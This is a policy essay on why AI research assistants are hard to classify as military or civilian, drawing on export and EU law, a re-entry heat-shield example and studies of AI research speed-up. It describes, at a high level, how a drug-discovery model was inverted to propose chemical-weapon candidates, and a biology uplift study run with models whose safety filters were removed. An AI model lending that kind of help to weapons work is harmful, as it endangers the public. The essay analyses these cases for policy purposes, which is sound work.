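# AI models that assist research, between military and civilian use

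## What makes an AI capability military, civilian or dual-use?

AI models that assist research are general-purpose programs that scientists and engineers use to search the literature, write simulation code, propose designs, plan experiments and analyse results. The work looks much the same whether the project is a medicine, a weather satellite or a missile. This complicates arms control, export licensing and parts of AI law, which treat military and civilian technology differently and so require officials to decide which one they are dealing with. Export law also has a dual-use category for goods, software and technology that serve both purposes, and the European Union has had common rules for it since 1994. Whether AI models belong in that category depends on what makes a technology military, and people give at least four different answers to that question.

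### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output, such as an answer or a corrected page. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The developer's software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, compares its outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly, many times over. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model or alter it with further training. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish theirs, and anyone can download such an open-weight model.

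Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Compute is the computing power that training and inference use. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips linked in large data centres, according to *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) that describes the situation in 2024. Developers own those chips or rent them from a cloud company. The brief also notes a difference that matters for any attempt at control, which is that chips are physical objects and so easier to trace than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy and send.

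A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can lose this label within months without becoming less capable.

EU lawyers regulate models, but also something slightly different, the AI system. Under Article 3 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), this is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Roughly, the model is the engine and the system is the product around it, with an interface and perhaps search tools or filters. (The Act's "infers" is wider than the engineers' "inference". Recital 12 includes the derivation of models from data, which an engineer would call training.)

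### Two meanings of "dual-use"

People who discuss AI use "dual-use" in two senses, often without noticing when they switch. The term can distinguish civilian from military uses, as in export control, or beneficial from harmful uses, as in the life sciences. CFG takes the first sense from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on the export of arms and sensitive technology. The brief's example of the second is a US rule on pathogen research, which defines "dual-use research" as work that might affect public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment or national security, whether or not a military is involved.

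Whether a use of a model is military is a separate question from whether it is a misuse. Using a model to write fraudulent emails to pensioners is harmful, but nobody would call it military. If an air force uses a model to design a better ejection seat, that is a military use, though few people would call it a misuse.

American policy has blended the two senses. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the term "dual-use foundation models" for general-purpose models that could be dangerous in certain ways. CFG summarizes these dangers as help with biological weapons, exploitation of software flaws, deception of the public and self-replication. That list draws more on the life-science sense than on the military one. The EU's AI Act does not apply the term to models, although it covers some of the same dangers. CFG found that, as of 2024, states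 had not agreed on whether advanced AI counts as dual-use, surely in part because they did not all mean the same thing by the term.

The two senses overlap when the harmful use is a weapon. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes the best-known case, in which a model that scientists use to discover new drugs suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons, including nerve agents, in six hours. Nobody made the substances, and the article acknowledges that existing controls on chemical warfare agents would limit or prevent some of that development. The case still fits both senses, since a tool for medicine could serve a harmful purpose and that purpose was a weapon. From here on, "dual-use" means usable for both civilian and military purposes, and the life-science sense matters only where the harmful use is a weapon.

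### Four tests

*The challenges of regulating dual-use technologies in arms control*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes AI as a general-purpose or enabling technology, with civilian uses such as agricultural drones, care robots and chatbots, and military uses such as autonomous weapons. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether AI as a whole is military. Classification has to start with something more specific, and there are four ways to do it.

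The design test classifies a technology by the purpose its makers built it for. It suits objects with a single purpose, and it settles the classification before anything is sold. But technologies move beyond their original uses. The satellite navigation system GPS began in defence and now has widespread commercial uses. AI mostly moves from civilian to military use, and The Ploughshares Monitor points out that civilian developers know their products might have dual uses but do not design with those uses in mind. An arms-control expert will therefore learn very little from their design documents.

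The end-user test classifies a capability by who uses it. A seller can often apply the test at the time of sale, if the customer is who they claim to be. Its weakness is that armies also buy payroll software, and companies that make fighter aircraft may also make airliners.

The end-use test classifies a capability by what the user does with it. This is closest to what most people mean by "military", and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a version of it, the general-purpose criterion, which prohibits a substance based on why someone holds it. However, the use happens after the sale, and the seller often can't see it.

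The capability test classifies a technology by what it can do, regardless of who holds it or why. An evaluator can apply it in advance, without trusting anyone's account of their intentions. Its drawback is that it is broad, and could count even an ordinary lorry as having a military use because it can carry shells.

A missile-guidance system is military in every respect. Its makers built it to steer a missile, armed forces buy it and use it to hit targets, and it can do little else. A crop-yield forecaster, which estimates a harvest from weather records and satellite images, is civilian in all the same respects. An intelligence service could run the forecaster to find out whether a rival is heading for a food shortage, which would change the end user and the end use. But this case is unusual and narrow, because the program can only forecast harvests.

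A general model that helps engineers is another matter.

| Test | Missile-guidance system | Crop-yield forecaster | General model that helps engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Military | Civilian | Civilian, or no field in particular |
| End user | Military | Civilian | Depends on the customer |
| End use | Military | Civilian | Depends on the task |
| Capability | Military | Civilian | Both |

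The answers in the last column differ from row to row, and two of them can change from one hour to the next. A military end user can also have a civilian end use, and the reverse. An engineer at a missile manufacturer may ask the model to tidy up a presentation on workplace safety. A university engineer with no formal military connection may ask it to calculate how a nose cone heats up on re-entry, for a project that a defence ministry pays for. The end-user test would flag the presentation but not the nose cone calculation.

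Armed forces have already taken up models of this general kind. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small". Its table of military systems includes Defense Llama, which the US company Scale AI built for command, targeting and report writing, and ChatBIT, from China's People's Liberation Army, both listed as demonstrated but not deployed. Both are based on Llama, a family of open-weight models that Meta released for general use, so the design test would have classed Llama itself as civilian.

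Their own proposal is to judge military systems by behaviour rather than by labels or intentions. Extra oversight would apply to systems that meet two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that brings AI-specific risks, such as misidentified targets, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice. This sensibly refines the capability test for weapons and command software, but it would not cover research assistance. A model that helps design a warhead fails the second condition, however much it contributes to the weapon, because it gives no advice on whom to strike.

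### How EU law mixes the tests

Legislators have not chosen one test and kept to it. Two EU laws show this well, because each starts from a different one.

The European Union's *Union regime for the control of exports* (2021), formally Regulation 2021/821, governs the export of dual-use items. Its Article 2(1), as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, defines them as items, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". The definition depends on what an item can be used for, regardless of the maker's intention or the buyer's identity. It also includes items that can help someone design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. This addition connects the two meanings of "dual-use", because it covers such items whether the weapon-maker is an army or a sect, but the short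 definition in EUR-Lex's plain-language summary, *Dual use export controls*, unfortunately omits it.

Read literally, the definition covers general AI models, but it also covers laptops and spreadsheets, so it cannot by itself determine what needs a licence. The regulation narrows the field with a common list of controlled items, its Annex I, and with the other three tests. Under recital 2, authorities consider an item's intended end use and the risk that it will be diverted to another user or use. Recital 16 allows them to stop goods in transit when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. For unlisted surveillance technology, recital 8 combines a design test (whether items are "specially designed" for covert surveillance) with concern about end users complicit in serious human rights violations. Export lists elsewhere often use "specially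 designed" and a related term, "required". The breadth of the basic definition also matters beyond licensing, because the European Union uses that definition, with some exceptions, to specify which dual-use goods its sanctions on Iran cover.

The European Union's AI Act defines its military exclusion by end use. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies "with or without modification" of the system, so it does not depend on what the system was designed for. It also applies whatever type of entity is involved, so a private contractor is treated the same as a ministry. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force and that national security remains the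 sole responsibility of the member states.

Recital 24 covers systems with both military and civilian uses. (Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding on their own.) If a company sells an engineering assistant to both a carmaker and an army, the system falls under the Act and the company must comply, but the army remains free to use it for military purposes, and that use stays outside the Act. The army's use would also be outside the Act if the company had sold the assistant only to civilian customers and the army had then adopted it. Conversely, if a civil-protection agency borrows a system that a defence ministry developed for itself, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act, and the agency must make it comply if it does not already.

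So the exclusion depends on how software is used, and the Act can cover one use of a program while excluding another. This works fairly well for a market regulation, because a company has to comply as soon as it has civilian customers, and nobody needs to find out what the army is doing with its copy. To enforce a rule meant to restrain military use, someone would have to find that out.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed other parts of Article 2 but left the exclusion in paragraph 3 unchanged. Even officials who know the law can confuse the tests when they summarise it. The European Commission's website describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national-security purposes. That is a design test, and it gives a different result for the kind of model discussed here. If a ministry buys a general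 model off the shelf and uses it only for defence, the article exempts the model in that use. The Commission's wording, over which the article prevails, would not exempt it, because nobody designed the model for defence.

The Act covers public security and law enforcement but not national security, and the two kinds of security are hard to tell apart in practice, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog. The exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, while the Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Selling a model to military as well as civilian customers therefore does not seem to exempt its developer from those duties.

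Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research, so this exclusion does depend on design. A model that a laboratory builds purely to study proteins can qualify. Under recital 25, any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act, including the general models that most scientists and engineers now use for help.

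## Why does help with research fall between the two?

An observer learns little from a single request like the nose cone calculation, but might learn more from a whole engineering project. Protecting a vehicle from heat as it re-enters the atmosphere is a good project to follow from start to finish, because a spacecraft capsule and the warhead of a long-range missile both need it. Both move so fast that they compress the air in front of them, which makes it hot enough to destroy most materials.

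Suppose an engineer does this work with the help of a general AI model, and an observer can read every message between the engineer and the model but knows nothing else about the engineer. A company that runs a model on its own servers may see this much, but a foreign government usually can't.

### One heat shield in five tasks

The engineer starts by asking what researchers already know about heat-resistant materials. The model searches the literature, compares published tests and identifies where their results differ. Space agencies and universities have published on this for decades. The observer sees a reading list that would look much the same if a student had requested it for a thesis.

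Next the engineer needs a simulation. The model writes and debugs a program that estimates how hot air flows around an object and how heat soaks through its outer layer. The physics is the same for any object, so the program can be the same too. Only the input file differs, because it describes the vehicle's shape, material and path through the air. The engineer can fill it in later, on a computer the model can't access, so the observer sees ordinary scientific programming.

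In the design search, the model runs the simulation many times to find a better heat shield, and the engineer has to tell it what "better" means, which is the first sign of the design's purpose. A capsule with a crew must slow down gently enough for people to survive, and eventually enough for parachutes to open. A warhead's designers want it to stay fast and hit a particular place. These goals favour different shapes, broad and blunt for the capsule and usually slender for the warhead. A limit on deceleration based on what passengers can bear is therefore some evidence that the heat shield is for a crewed capsule.

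An observer who finds no such limit learns much less, because plenty of civilian spacecraft carry no passengers. Some capsules that bring samples back from deep space enter the atmosphere faster than a missile warhead does. Designers of very fast aircraft are also interested in slender shapes. And the engineer may never ask the model the revealing question. If a colleague has already settled the shape, the engineer only needs to find the lightest layer that keeps the inside below a certain temperature, and that request could be for either vehicle.

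The engineer then asks for a test plan. Before anyone flies a heat shield, technicians hold samples of it in a jet of very hot gas. The model works out which samples to test, for how long and with which sensors. The observer sees a table of temperatures and times. An expert might guess from it what the vehicle is, but not reliably. A flight test would reveal far more, since a capsule comes down under a parachute to a waiting recovery team and a warhead normally does not. But anyone watching the test range could see that without reading the engineer's messages, and by then the model has done most of its work.

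Finally, the model analyses the results. It cleans up the sensor readings, discards a faulty one, compares the rest with the simulation and suggests corrections. The observer sees columns of numbers and again cannot tell what the work is for, even if that was apparent during the design search.

So even an observer with the complete record can see the purpose clearly at only one point, somewhere in the middle, and only if the engineer is candid.

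### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of the ambiguity comes from the tasks, because engineers search, program, simulate and analyse whether a vehicle is military or civilian. A filter that blocked these tasks would block engineering in general.

Research also begins with general questions and becomes more specific as a design takes shape, so a model may have given much of its help before there is evidence of the purpose. An official who waits for that evidence acts too late, but deciding earlier means approving or refusing the military and civilian uses together. There may also be no purpose to discover yet, since a university group can study a heat-resistant material for years before anyone decides what to use it for.

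The model's output is also information, which people can copy and reuse. Research results moved between military and civilian use long before AI. In the early 1950s H. Julian Allen, an engineer at NACA, the American aeronautics agency that became NASA, was working on missile warheads when he worked out that a blunt object survives re-entry better than a pointed one. The agency at first kept the result secret, but NASA later used it for the capsules that carried its first astronauts. Civilian results can just as easily reach weapons programmes. An official who knew all the facts could correctly classify a heat-shield project as civilian, and a weapons programme could still use its simulation software ten years later.

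Another cause is that one model serves every field. An older engineering program might calculate re-entry heating and nothing else, so a government could require a license for that program without restricting other software. A general model calculates re-entry heating but also drafts patent applications and explains tax law, so a government that restricts it because of the heating calculation restricts all its other uses too. Developers could try to remove the relevant knowledge instead, but aircraft designers and furnace makers also need much of it.

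A model can even contribute to a weapon without anyone asking it about one. Engineers at an AI company may use a model to write training software or plan experiments on new models, and this may produce a better model that helps with heat shields, medicines and whatever else its users are working on. An observer would see only software development. This link is looser than the others because the gain reaches a weapons programme only if the programme can get the better model, and it matters only to the extent that analysis and design, rather than testing or manufacturing, were holding the programme back.

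### The GPT dilemma

In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey, a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes about foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many different tasks. ("GPT" seems to be a play on "general-purpose technology".) Hickey argues that states will want these models throughout their economies because they raise productivity, and that the same models will strengthen their armed forces. A rival has to guess at a state's intentions in adopting them, and may guess wrong. He thinks some capabilities may be purely military or purely civilian, but many fall in between, and he gives models that assist research and development as an example.

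Hickey looks for ambiguity in four places, asking at each how easily another state could distinguish civilian from military use. Model inputs are the data, algorithms and compute that go into training. Model capabilities are what the trained model can do. System use cases cover the software and hardware around the model and the tasks people give it. Deployment covers how institutions use the system, including whether armed forces and civilians use the same version. Hickey acknowledges that the four overlap in time, since developers often keep training a model after its release.

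The table sets his ratings beside the heat-shield project.

| Where to look | How easily another state can tell, according to Hickey | In the heat-shield project |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: data | Low | Public papers on heat shields are useful for both vehicles |
| Inputs: algorithms | Very low | The developer trains the model in the same way for both |
| Inputs: compute | Low to medium | The same chips can run the model and the simulation for both |
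| Capabilities | Falls as models become more general and more expert | A model that is good at capsules is good at much of the warhead problem |
| Use cases: software | Medium | The design goals may reveal the purpose, if the engineer states them |
| Use cases: hardware | High | The model never becomes part of the vehicle |
| Deployment | Rises if military and civilian versions specialise, falls if civilian advances spill over | Both projects can use the same commercial model |

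Most of the ratings fit the example well, except for the hardware row, which matters because it contains the only unqualified "high". Hickey has in mind models that become part of a weapon or a command system, where an outsider can look at the equipment and watch how a state tests and deploys it. One of his examples is Aegis, an American missile-defence system whose purpose was clear because it can stop short- and medium-range missiles but is poor at anything else. When the United States planned in 2009 to deploy it against a threat from Iran, Vladimir Putin was supportive, because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. A model that helps design a warhead is not deployed with it. The warhead need not contain any AI, so inspecting it would not show which model helped.

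Chips raise a similar problem. Hickey argues that battlefield equipment needs durable and reliable chips more than fast ones, so the type of chip in a shipment gives outsiders a clue about its purpose. But he notes that this clue may fail for military research, which could use some off-the-shelf chips. Military research is also the relevant case for AI models that assist research.

The data row is more promising than its rating suggests. Developers first train a model on an enormous general collection of text, and then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set. Hickey points out that the specialised set is better evidence of an actor's plans than the general one. If the engineer's employer fine-tunes a model on secret measurements from warhead flights, anyone who saw those files would know the purpose at once, but the employer will not show them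 to anyone. Fine-tuning also takes few resources, so a state can convert a civilian model quickly.

For deployment, Hickey suggests describing how strongly civilian progress carries over to military use with the ratio *y/x*, where *x* is the percentage improvement in civilian models and *y* is the resulting percentage improvement in military capability. If a 20 percent improvement in civilian models led to a 2 percent improvement in military capability, the ratio would be 0.1. A ratio near 1 means that the two are closely tied and hard to distinguish. The ratio is a conceptual aid and cannot be measured, because nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. Hickey judged it to be low in 2024, because armed forces had barely adopted foundation models and the models were not reliable enough for many military jobs. He expected it to rise if models began to drive scientific advances.

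However, the ratio can be low for two different reasons. Military uses may differ from civilian ones, which would help an observer tell them apart, or armies may be slow to buy software, which would not. A weapons laboratory that adopts a commercial model late is no easier to distinguish from a civilian laboratory than one that adopts it early.

### A drug-discovery model turned around

In chemistry, a single setting in a design search determined the purpose of the drug-discovery demonstration that produced 40,000 candidate weapons. The demonstration began when Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines, had to prepare a conference presentation on how others might misuse that kind of AI. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds the conference every two years to discuss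 scientific developments that might threaten security.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's software, which has one part that proposes new molecules and another that predicts how they would behave in the body. Normally, predicted toxicity counts against a molecule, which filters out drugs that would poison patients. For the demonstration, the researchers changed the software to favour molecules it predicted would be toxic. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) describes the change as "a couple tweaks".

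The company used its everyday software, computers and staff for the exercise. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* remarks on how eerily the exercise resembled the company's ordinary work. The program generated molecules and predicted their toxicity both before and after the change, so an observer would have had to read the scoring rule to notice the difference.

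A model's task can be clear when the reason for it is not. The researchers ran the model to search for poisons, but they did so to warn others, and one of the four worked at Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the Swiss defence ministry. By the end-use test this was protective research, but someone who knew only the task would have misjudged the researchers.

The demonstration is limited evidence about weapons. Nobody made the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as the software predicted or whether a chemist could make them. An attacker would also still need ingredients, equipment and skill. Von Csefalvay (2022) argued in *A different shade of grey*, a reply published within weeks, that the fear of AI-invented chemical weapons is unreasonable because the world already has more than enough chemical warfare agents. This is a good objection to the idea that the software gave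 anyone a dangerous new power, but the point about classification would hold even if all 40,000 molecules turned out to be useless.

The researchers wanted to change attitudes more than they wanted a ban. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper, co-written by King's academic Filippa Lentzos, as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs. The team briefed the White House science office, and Lentzos told Scientific American that the work could be a starting point for policy.

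Policymakers did take up the subject, some critics think too eagerly. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that debate about AI and national security has focused too much on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected what armed forces already do with AI, especially surveillance and the selection of targets. They are right that those are the uses killing people now. Research assistance is harder to classify than targeting software, but that doesn't mean it is more dangerous.

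### Weapons laboratories that also do open science

Three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, look after the country's nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. They also do a lot of ordinary science, sometimes on the same machines.

Venado is a supercomputer at Los Alamos that began operating in 2024. In its first year, scientists used it to research new materials, DNA and the treatment of disease, and the electricity grid. In 2025 the laboratory moved it to a classified network, as it had always planned. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was now running o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Their subjects include safeguards against biological threats and the aging of plutonium, which Defense Daily's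 *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* connects to research for the nuclear weapons stockpile.

Teresa Robbins, the acting head of the NNSA, said the agency was using AI for "analyzing diagnostic data, optimizing experimental designs and improving our facility operations". Data analysis and test planning are two of the five tasks in the heat-shield project, and her description could equally apply to a hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, which announced the agreement behind this work, also mentions improvements in healthcare and energy. According to Los Alamos, staff across the national laboratories now use OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes, both scientific and military. These statements don't measure how much the models help, but they show that Hickey's description of military adoption as very limited,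 which was reasonable in 2024, had started to go out of date a year later.

The laboratories have also found that one commercial model does not serve every purpose equally well. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes their attempt to train their own, which has produced a working prototype. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions relevant to the NNSA's work because the specialised data they would need is kept inside the laboratories. The three sites could not easily share that data with each other, so they used federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own files and sends only the updated weights to the others. Software then averages the three sets of weights, and the next round of training starts from the result.

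Khlaaf and her colleagues argue on more general grounds that the hardware and software of AI are the same everywhere and that training data distinguishes one system from another. They also think that narrow models built for a particular military task do it better than general ones, and they want controls to concentrate on training data. The weapons laboratories' experience suggests that they have a point, at least for the last and most secret part of the work, where the military model may really be different from the civilian one.

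But most of a research project comes before that part. The same laboratories that complain about commercial models have put one on a classified supercomputer, presumably because much of weapons science is programming, statistics and ordinary physics. Even their private model depends on civilian technology, since the team trained it with open-source software from Nvidia and Meta. An outsider who saw only these tools would again learn nothing about the model's purpose.

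The US government has since decided to do this kind of research on a much larger scale, without separating the civilian part from the military part. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 24 November, puts the Department of Energy in charge of a national effort to speed up science with AI, which it compares to the Manhattan Project. The department is to build a single American Science and Security Platform with supercomputers, simulation tools, robotic laboratories, specialised models for different sciences, and AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) to explore designs and evaluate experiments. The platform would cover almost all of the heat-shield project. The order also aims to speed up the development of AI itself, so the indirect route from AI research to everything else is official policy.

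The order names six priority fields, including biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. Weapons are not among them, but the projects officials drew up from these fields include weapons work. In February 2026, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* listed 26 problems for the mission to work on. They include "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality" and "Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence", which means materials for nuclear weapons. More than 15 agencies contributed to a later list of 33 entries, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*. It includes cures for childhood cancer and "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems".

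Other documents suggest that the projects share their tools, though the titles alone don't prove it. In a fact sheet on the mission, the Department of Energy says its civilian offices and the NNSA will form joint teams with shared governance and common standards. Even the drug-discovery entry on the longer list involves the military. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) will contribute facilities for screening and validating drugs, and the plan is to favour existing drugs whose new uses promise both "clinical and national security impact".

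The mission has kept growing. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced its first selected projects and more than $800 million in commitments from partners. GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI-enabled research* reports the launch of an American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and computers across the department's laboratories. An official at the July summit predicted that every federally funded researcher would eventually have AI "in the loop", from discovery to "strategic capabilities".

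The department still has to keep some of this work separate, and it does so mainly by controlling people, data and networks. Trump's order requires it to vet users and collaborators and to make outside partners comply with the rules on classified information and exports. When Venado changed from open science to weapons research, the laboratory moved it to a different network and changed who could log in. These methods work inside a government's own laboratories because the staff know what they are working on and managers can ask them, so nobody has to infer the work's purpose from what the model writes.

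## How much does AI speed up research that leads to weapons?

The Genesis Mission rests on the belief that AI makes research much faster. It probably does, but a large speed-up on a single task can mean a modest one for the research project and a small one for the programme that puts a weapon into service. Suppose a model writes a re-entry simulation in an hour that would have taken an engineer a week. The heat-shield project will not finish forty times sooner, because technicians still have to make the samples and wait their turn at the jet of hot gas. Work on the missile that carries the heat shield will speed up even less, since the missile also needs engines, a factory, flight tests and trained crews.

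### Tasks inside an AI company

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on how its own staff use AI. In September 2026 it introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where people don't use AI, to AL5, where AI works on its own. At AL3 the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

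Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it, and no part that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1 percent in March, so nearly all of the rise happened between March and August.

This is a remarkable change, but the index measures how people and software divide the work, not how fast it gets done. A task that Claude leads might take a tenth of the usual time, or longer than usual once the supervisor has corrected the result. Anthropic also graded itself, using its own models and internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the assessment.

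Anthropic's evidence on speed comes mostly from asking its staff. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that a model called Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. People are bad at this kind of estimate. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, criticised Anthropic for relying on another staff survey in a February risk report. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so programmers would probably not see the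 same slowdown today, but there is less reason to think that they have become better at estimating their own speed.

### Whole research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could carry out a research project from beginning to end. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so it could not look up the answer. They then asked the researchers who wrote that paper, and who had spent months on the question, to grade the result as if it were a conference submission.

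The group did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. They also avoided the loop of errors that most of the colleagues the group surveyed beforehand had expected.

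The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and gave up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents their drafts were not good enough, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

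Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the group repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in much the same way. Newer models, some of which the group plans to test, may do better. The gentic.news summary also gives a more encouraging figure from Anthropic, which compared the next steps that people and models chose in research sessions. The best model made the better choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But a model could choose next steps well and still not notice that the whole approach has failed.

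Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. Some AI development involves improving a well-defined score, and agents have already beaten human experts at several such tasks. It is also uncertain how much weapons development depends on open-ended research. An agent that cannot write a good paper about heat shields may still be very good at finding the lightest one that keeps the inside below a certain temperature. Weapons engineers have many problems like that, and an agent's poor judgement about what is worth publishing would matter little in solving them.

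In mathematics, AI has come much closer to completing whole projects. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all generated by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims to settle a question open since the 1940s.

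Checking the manuscripts has taken much longer than three hours each. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel has not endorsed the findings.

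Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to the article, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He would also like OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. That would help others estimate how reliable such a model is, because the successes alone don't show how often it fails.

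People still have work to do even when a proof is written in Lean. In September OpenAI announced that the same model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to put it into Lean and check it. About a month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version did not match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, this is probably not fatal, because Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though not the one in the paper. But mathematicians had spent weeks trying to follow the model's proof.

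Mathematics is also close to the most favourable case for AI, because it needs no furnace or test range and a computer can check a proof if someone translates it properly into a formal language. By contrast, a simulation can only predict whether a heat shield will survive re-entry, so engineers still have to heat a real one.

Progress in experimental science has been slower for this reason, although it is picking up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short". In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, a useful property in medicines, and that the designs worked for 14 of 15 targets. This success rate is impressive, though it is the company's own figure. The claim rests on laboratory tests, as eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated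 in Lab Tests* (2026) reports, and Claude could not have established it by designing more proteins.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

One large experiment bears more directly on weapons because it tested skills needed to make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

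For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together resembled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce is commonly used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

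The other results were somewhat better for AI. The group with AI did better in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave participants a modest benefit, but it might have made them somewhat less successful or more than doubled their chances.

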